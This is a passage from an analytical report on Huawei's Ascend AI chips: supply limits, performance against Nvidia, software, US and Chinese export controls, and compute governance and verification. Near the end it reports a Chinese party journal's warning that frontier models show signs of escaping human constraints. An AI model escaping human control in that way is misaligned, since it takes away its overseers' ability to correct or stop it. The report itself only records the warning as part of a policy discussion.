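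SemiAnalysis and McGuire disagree about whether SMIC is still a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 and that Ascend would need less than half of SMIC's advanced production. McGuire reads the 950's lower speed as a sign that SMIC is struggling, and suspects that TSMC made most or all of the earlier dies. In April 2026, Cygnus still described foundry supply as a major constraint in *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race*.

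Epoch AI believes the 950PR does not use HBM. If that is right, something other than HBM must limit half of Huawei's planned output, probably the supply of logic dies, packaging or ordinary memory.

### Will supply meet demand by 2029?

McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse, because demand for AI computing grows exponentially while Chinese output grows linearly. The memory forecasts that Epoch AI uses are more favourable to Xu, with CXMT's HBM capacity reaching 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, 20 times its level three years earlier. In an optimistic scenario for all Chinese memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. This is a rough calculation for the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications.

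Growth on that scale could satisfy Chinese customers even though it would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, whose output in 2028 alone would be about 100 million H100-equivalents. Xu's forecast is about the balance between supply and demand, so shorter waiting times and lower prices would be evidence for it. But a slump in demand would also shorten waiting times and lower prices, even if Huawei's manufacturing had not improved.

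### How the performance gap changes by 2028

Xu told the roundtable that Huawei's single-chip designs have no problems and that only Chinese manufacturing processes hold them back. The process is a large handicap. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. But this twofold difference doesn't explain the whole performance gap, since even Nvidia's older B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in FP4. Poor yields, which push Huawei towards smaller dies, account for part of the rest, as do power limits, clock speed and the design of the arithmetic units.

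Epoch AI expected Nvidia's Rubin to have about 17.5 times the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, comparing single chips at 35 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. It published this forecast before Huawei moved the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027. The 960 should reach 4 PFLOPS, which would roughly halve the gap for customers who can get one.

The comparison of total output depends on how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, counting only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM.

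| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 × | 11 × |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 × | 9 × |
| Total computing power | about 200 × | about 100 × |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 × | 2.9 × |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 × | 32 × |

The 200-fold figure for 2026 is much larger than the earlier estimate that Nvidia made about 26 times as much computing power, because it includes only 240,000 Ascend chips. It leaves out the 950PR, even though that chip's memory is probably Chinese too. Including the 950PR reduces Nvidia's advantage over Ascend chips with only Chinese memory to about 46-fold.

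By 2028 Huawei should have much more HBM, but Nvidia will have moved to faster chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will deliver 38 PFLOPS in FP4 with 256 GB of memory. The Ascend 960 has 4 PFLOPS and 288 GB. Early reports gave the Rubin Ultra 1 TB of memory, and later ones as little as 192 GB. With 1 TB per chip, Nvidia would lose most of its ninefold advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

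The earlier launch of the 960DT does not change this calculation much. The 960 has twice the computing power of a 144 GB 950DT but also needs twice the memory. While HBM remains the limit, Huawei could make faster chips sooner and still produce no more computing power in total. Xu acknowledged at the roundtable that the 960 could not progress without progress in HBM.

Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so being three or four years behind matters less. A B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 speed of a 950DT but only twice the bandwidth (8 TB/s compared with 4). At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $40,000 and $20,000, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters most in the decode stage, where it is the main limit on speed. Independent measurements of speed and power use, with both chips running the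 same model, would show how much of this advantage holds in practice. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the older 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, below the 80% its specifications suggest.

### What LogicFolding could change after 2030

SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%. Huawei's plan to quadruple chip speed between the 950 and the 970 therefore depends mostly on putting more silicon in each package, which makes packaging harder and uses more wafers.

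LogicFolding, Huawei's longer-term answer, splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. Tiny copper pads connect the dies, so some signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long route across one die. Huawei reports that its folded 2026 Kirin phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power and speed gains come from different settings, so a phone cannot have both at once.

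Huawei plans the first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, for 2030. In 2031 it aims to match the density of a 1.4nm process, about 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Two layers of its present technology can reach only about 310 million, so Huawei would need more layers or denser circuits.

AI chips will be much harder to fold than phone chips. A phone processor uses about 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, and the heat has to escape through the stack. Yield would also be lower. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone example, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only one or two in a hundred stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but it would require aligning each die separately.

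If LogicFolding works, it will mainly help with computing power per gigabyte, where Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to grow. It won't save wafers, because each stack still needs two dies. Stacking memory on top of logic could also raise bandwidth, since connections could cover the whole face of the die instead of only its edges. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028 using a 1.6nm process, so Huawei would adopt the technique later and with larger transistors.

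### Opening CANN to outside developers

Software can affect performance as much as the chip does. Epoch AI cites tests in which changing only the inference software made one Nvidia system generate nearly five times as many tokens per second. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature.

Xu announced in August 2025 that Huawei would make its money in AI from hardware and open up the software. He said in his 2025 keynote that customers had raised many problems with Ascend after DeepSeek released its model. Huawei planned to publish the source code of its CANN software for the 910B and 910C by 31 December 2025, except for the compiler and virtual instruction set, where it would open only the interfaces. Versions for later chips would follow when those chips launched. Huawei also promised outside developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year,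 according to its *Ascend* (2025).

Huawei seems to have kept its main promise about CANN, though perhaps not by the deadline. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported on 13 February 2026 that the work was complete, but gave no completion date. Huawei (2026) listed CANN as open source and open access in a presentation that April.

Adoption is harder to judge. Huawei claimed 4 million Ascend developers in February, but in September David Wang put monthly active developers at 5,270, according to AsiaOne. The two figures must measure very different things, and the smaller one is probably a better guide to regular use.

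At the roundtable, Liao Heng said that CUDA had been an overwhelming advantage for Nvidia only two years earlier, because researchers had learned to work with it and with PyTorch, a framework for building models. He argued that newer models have such fine-grained parts that PyTorch code alone no longer runs them efficiently. Leading labs now write large custom programs for the chip in new languages, which makes CUDA less important to them. He thought Ascend's software was close to matching Nvidia's and might already match it.

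This argument is reasonable for the few labs that are able to write such programs, but it applies less to ordinary developers who want their existing code to work. The Ascend 950 should help them somewhat, since it supports the style of parallel programming CUDA is based on. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA, but thinks the gap could close if Chinese labs run more of their work on Ascend and report the problems they find, as American labs have long done for Nvidia.

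### DeepSeek's use of Ascend

DeepSeek's experience supports Liao more on running models than on training them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By 2026 DeepSeek was relying on Huawei to serve its customers. It said prices for its V4-Pro model could fall once Huawei delivered the Ascend 950 in volume, according to Index.vn's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips drive domestic AI expansion*.

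On 4 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to a Ukrainian translation of the report, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), the plan was described by anonymous sources, and filling the order could take more than a year. DeepSeek intended to use the chips to run its models. One source said it had no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training. Other outlets have gone further than the report by treating the plan as a sign that Ascend is ready to replace Nvidia.

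Huawei has made some progress on training. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910Cs (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, but post-training starts from a finished model and normally needs far less computing power than training one from scratch. Huawei has also reported training its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE entirely on Ascend, using about 6,000 chips in 2025. This shows that Ascend can train large models, but customers may find it harder because they don't know the hardware as well as Huawei's engineers do.

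Xu expects many Chinese models to train on 950DT SuperPoDs from 2027 and says tests have gone very well. The best evidence would be a leading model that an outside lab trained from scratch on these machines, with published figures for the number of chips, training time and interruptions.

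## What Huawei's plans mean for export controls and compute governance

How much Chinese labs use Ascend also depends on which other chips they can get. In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales to China. The US wants to limit Chinese labs' computing power, while China wants those labs to buy Chinese chips.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Nvidia is still allowed to sell its H200 to China under a US licence, but it has stopped doing so. The licensed chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’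 despite approvals* (2026). Beijing also requires import licences. When it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the third quarter, then told analysts on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, which would provide less than a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.

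Two days later, a new US rule closed much of another route, renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, wants to stop companies from getting round limits on physical shipments "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of its numbers in bits. An H100's total is about 15,800 and an Ascend 950's is 8,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s or 1,500 Ascend 950s.

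Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. The Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to keep most of their H200s abroad, but the US now restricts the overseas data centres that would run them.

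The US has controlled HBM exports separately since December 2024. McGuire points out that the H200 contains a type of HBM that the US bans from export to China on its own. Controls on chipmaking tools are strictest for advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and much looser for the equipment Huawei needs to stack dies. Epoch AI found that China can still import most of the machines that align, bond and inspect the layers, although US rules cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal. Huawei can therefore get much of what it needs for two-layer chips, but would have more trouble improving yields or adding a third layer.

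The November rule also makes it harder for Huawei to obtain TSMC wafers through another company, as it did through Sophgo. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, and they now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is not on an approved list.

The main US measure on Ascend chips outside China is guidance from May 2025, in which BIS warned that using the 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world could violate US export law, because Huawei had probably broken that law in making them. The guidance predates the 950, but the same reasoning would apply to any advanced Chinese chip made with American tools and without a licence.

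### The case for the controls

Supporters of the export controls argue that they limit Huawei in two ways. According to Epoch AI, restrictions on HBM and lithography reduce the number of chips Huawei can make, and the lack of advanced nodes reduces the performance of each one. The two effects multiply, which is why the total computing power Huawei produces is so far behind Nvidia's.

McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, concludes that Huawei's weakness is evidence for the controls. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the only major American advantage. He calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would have given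 China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028.

This argument holds even if the controls do not stop Huawei altogether. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but says they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts". Even that depends on preventing large-scale smuggling, which the paper expects to be exceedingly difficult.

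McGuire's view of Beijing's motives now looks less accurate. In December 2025 he thought China was almost certainly refusing to import the weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing refused most of those too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

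### The case against them

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long opposed giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He had earlier described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument does not depend on his motives. If Chinese labs cannot buy Nvidia chips, they have to buy Ascend. Their purchases fund Huawei's next designs and their engineers find the faults in its software, so over time the controls could make Huawei a stronger competitor instead of holding it back.

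Independent analysts have found evidence for parts of this. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how supply risk, public investment and procurement mandates are leading Chinese buyers to replace foreign chips and equipment. Epoch AI adds that export controls push work onto Ascend, which could help Huawei learn earlier what new models require.

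The argument has two limits. Huawei already sells every Ascend it can make, so extra demand cannot raise its output until its suppliers expand. Beijing itself also now protects Huawei's market, so lifting the US controls would not necessarily bring the customers back to Nvidia.

The argument also applies much better to chips than to HBM or chipmaking tools. Selling Nvidia chips to China takes customers away from Huawei, whereas selling HBM to Huawei or tools to SMIC would increase the supply of Ascends. A government could consistently allow chip sales and ban sales of HBM and tools.

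Huang's own position has weakened. He lost his job on 12 November 2026 and returned on the 23rd to a company with a new board committee on national security and export controls (Tatlow, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, 2026). At the end of the month, congressional investigations were still weighing on Nvidia's business in China and South-East Asia (The Star, *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia*, 2026).

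### Xu's position

Xu's main argument is that China cannot rely on a seller who may change his mind. This makes the debate over how strict US controls should be less important to Huawei. If he is right, a looser rule would not restore China's trust, since the next administration could tighten it again. The on-and-off history of H200 sales supports his argument.

At the September 2026 roundtable, a journalist asked Xu what cooperation he hoped for between China and the United States. He said Chinese entrepreneurs all wanted peaceful coexistence and no government interference in market competition, according to 母. Companies should win customers through innovation, he said, instead of finding that they cannot buy what they want or sell what they make. He cited Huawei's research spending of more than 1.8 trillion yuan between 2007 and 2025 as an example of how to compete.

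This principle would also rule out Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia imports, which benefit Huawei. Xu did not mention these restrictions. He also expects the Chinese government to promote self-sufficiency across the whole semiconductor supply chain, which is hard to do without favouring domestic companies.

### Did the sanctions lead Huawei to link chips?

Xu has explained the origins of Huawei's approach in two ways. In his 2025 keynote, he said that Huawei had no access to advanced process nodes "for reasons we all know", and had therefore decided to focus on combining chips. A year later, he told the roundtable that the research on architecture and interconnects had started before the sanctions. He pointed to Huawei's 2018 AI strategy and the clusters it launched in 2019.

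The two accounts are compatible if the first is about Huawei's priorities and the second is about when the work began. Huawei launched its Atlas 900 cluster in September 2019, four months after the US put the company on the Entity List but a year before the company lost access to TSMC. A product that complex must have been in development before the listing. Xu says only that the research on UnifiedBus began in 2019, so it could have started before or after the listing.

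Huawei would probably have built large clusters even without the sanctions, since Google and Nvidia also link many chips despite having access to the best factories. But in 2019 Huawei was also claiming to have the world's most powerful AI processor, and it stopped competing on that measure after it lost access to advanced manufacturing. The sanctions probably made clusters the centre of its strategy rather than one part of it. The effect of the sanctions is clearer in the 950 chips, which have smaller dies and, in the 950PR, slower memory.

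Forrester reports that Xu said on stage in 2025 that export controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence. Huawei's published text of the keynote is milder and contains only the remark about process nodes. Xu also had a reason to change his emphasis in 2026, when he was presenting UnifiedBus as the future of AI computing everywhere. UnifiedBus is easier to sell that way if it did not begin as a way around sanctions.

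### Ascend outside China

Huawei has no plans for a full overseas launch of Ascend because it cannot meet demand at home. Xu said at the roundtable that a few countries needed the chips badly and that Huawei had supplied them in very small quantities. When a journalist asked about reports that Malaysia might use the 910C for a national AI system, Xu replied that Chinese customers with urgent needs come first, and that Huawei supplies only the few foreign customers who cannot buy elsewhere or who insist on a second supplier.

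The new US licence requirements could create more customers of the first kind, especially in South-East Asia, but for now Huawei has few chips to offer them. It can also serve foreign customers remotely, as its first 950DT cluster does, and may prefer this to shipping scarce hardware.

China may soon restrict exports of AI technology as well. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according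 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the final list covers the designs behind Huawei's SuperPoDs, Beijing will have some control over which countries can build them.

### What a separate supply chain means for compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large computing facilities are detectable because they take up space and use a lot of electricity. Chips can be counted, unlike ideas or data, and they are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to provide them. Only a few companies can make them, so governments can apply rules at a small number of points.

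Large data centres remain as easy to detect when the supply chain is Chinese, and may be easier. At the density Xu gave in 2025 for the Atlas 950, a cluster of 256,000 chips would fill about 5,000 cabinets and cover more than 31,000 square metres.

Counting the chips becomes much harder. Outsiders can estimate Nvidia's output from company accounts, but their estimates of China's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Undercounting Huawei's 2026 production by 10% would miss about 150,000 chips, enough for a very large training run.

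A government can still deny Chinese labs access to AI chips, but that power moves from Washington to Beijing. The Chinese government can stop Huawei from delivering finished Ascend chips to a Chinese lab. The United States cannot, though it can still withhold the tools and memory used to make them. Rules that the US imposes alone will lose force as Chinese production grows, but an agreement between the two governments could still work through a handful of companies, because China's advanced AI chips depend heavily on Huawei, SMIC and CXMT.

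Such an agreement would need verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten methods. Satellite images and energy monitoring need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Inspections of data centres and chip factories need its consent, and some other methods rely on features of the chips. Factory inspections would be especially valuable for Ascend because they could replace guesses about SMIC's output with records. They would not establish how many chips Huawei had already made or stockpiled.

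Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protections for whistleblowers. The US and Chinese governments are each unlikely to trust security features designed by the other's companies. Separate devices look more promising with two supply chains, because experts from both countries could inspect a single design and attach it to both Nvidia and Huawei machines. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies do not exist yet or need much more testing.

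### What one Ascend cluster could train

The cluster of about 256,000 chips that Huawei is deploying shows how much a country with a small share of the world's computing power can do. Suppose that it consists entirely of 950DTs, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FP8 operations a second, and that a training run uses 40% of this peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

256,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 8 × 10^26 operations

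The 40% is somewhat above the 35% that Huawei claims for large clusters, but even at 20% the total would be 4 × 10^26.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies above 10^26. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would pass the European threshold in 27 hours and the Californian one in 11 days. A lab that trained for 90 days could pass the Californian threshold with about 32,000 chips. Neither law would apply to a Chinese developer that kept its model out of those markets.

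On paper, the cluster equals about 129,000 H100s. This is less than 0.6% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and about 15% of what it expects from Huawei. A country's total computing power determines how many models it can train, how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. A single training run needs only a small part of that total, but the chips must be in one place and work well together. Controls that keep Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output can therefore put Chinese labs at a serious disadvantage without preventing any of them from training a very large model.

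The advantage of such a run would not last long. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for frontier training has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that continued, the leading labs would use almost 18 times as much after two years. However, the legal thresholds are fixed numbers, and a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

### Xu's answer to calls to slow AI down

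At the roundtable, a journalist asked Xu what Huawei thought of the leading American developers' calls to slow AI down. Xu first said that Chinese models are mostly open source, so people can see how far they have progressed. He said the main American companies have more computing power, and perhaps only they know how far they have got. People in China may therefore not feel the risks as strongly as those companies do, he said.

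Xu concluded that China still needs to speed up, and that it may come to share the American companies' view once it can really feel the risks. He said he had always believed that AI needs both development and risk control, and that people should steer it towards good and away from evil.

The American proposals are more specific. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

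Xu left open the possibility of agreement later, but he did not say what evidence would change his mind or who would judge it. Waiting until developers feel the risk is a weak safeguard if dangerous abilities appear suddenly or if a lab notices them only after releasing a model. Publishing a model also reveals less than he suggested, because outsiders see the finished product but not the stronger systems a lab may be testing. Huawei would also lose sales if Chinese labs slowed down.

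The time he is waiting for may come soon. If American developers are more worried because they have more computing power, Chinese developers will probably become more worried as their clusters grow. At the same roundtable, Liao Heng expected six or seven Chinese labs to be aiming for models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years.

Some official Chinese statements on AI risk are already stronger than Xu's. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*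 (2026). Neither the essay nor the agency called for China to slow down. Like Xu, the agency treats development and risk control as goals to pursue together, but it has begun to describe the rules that risk control would require.
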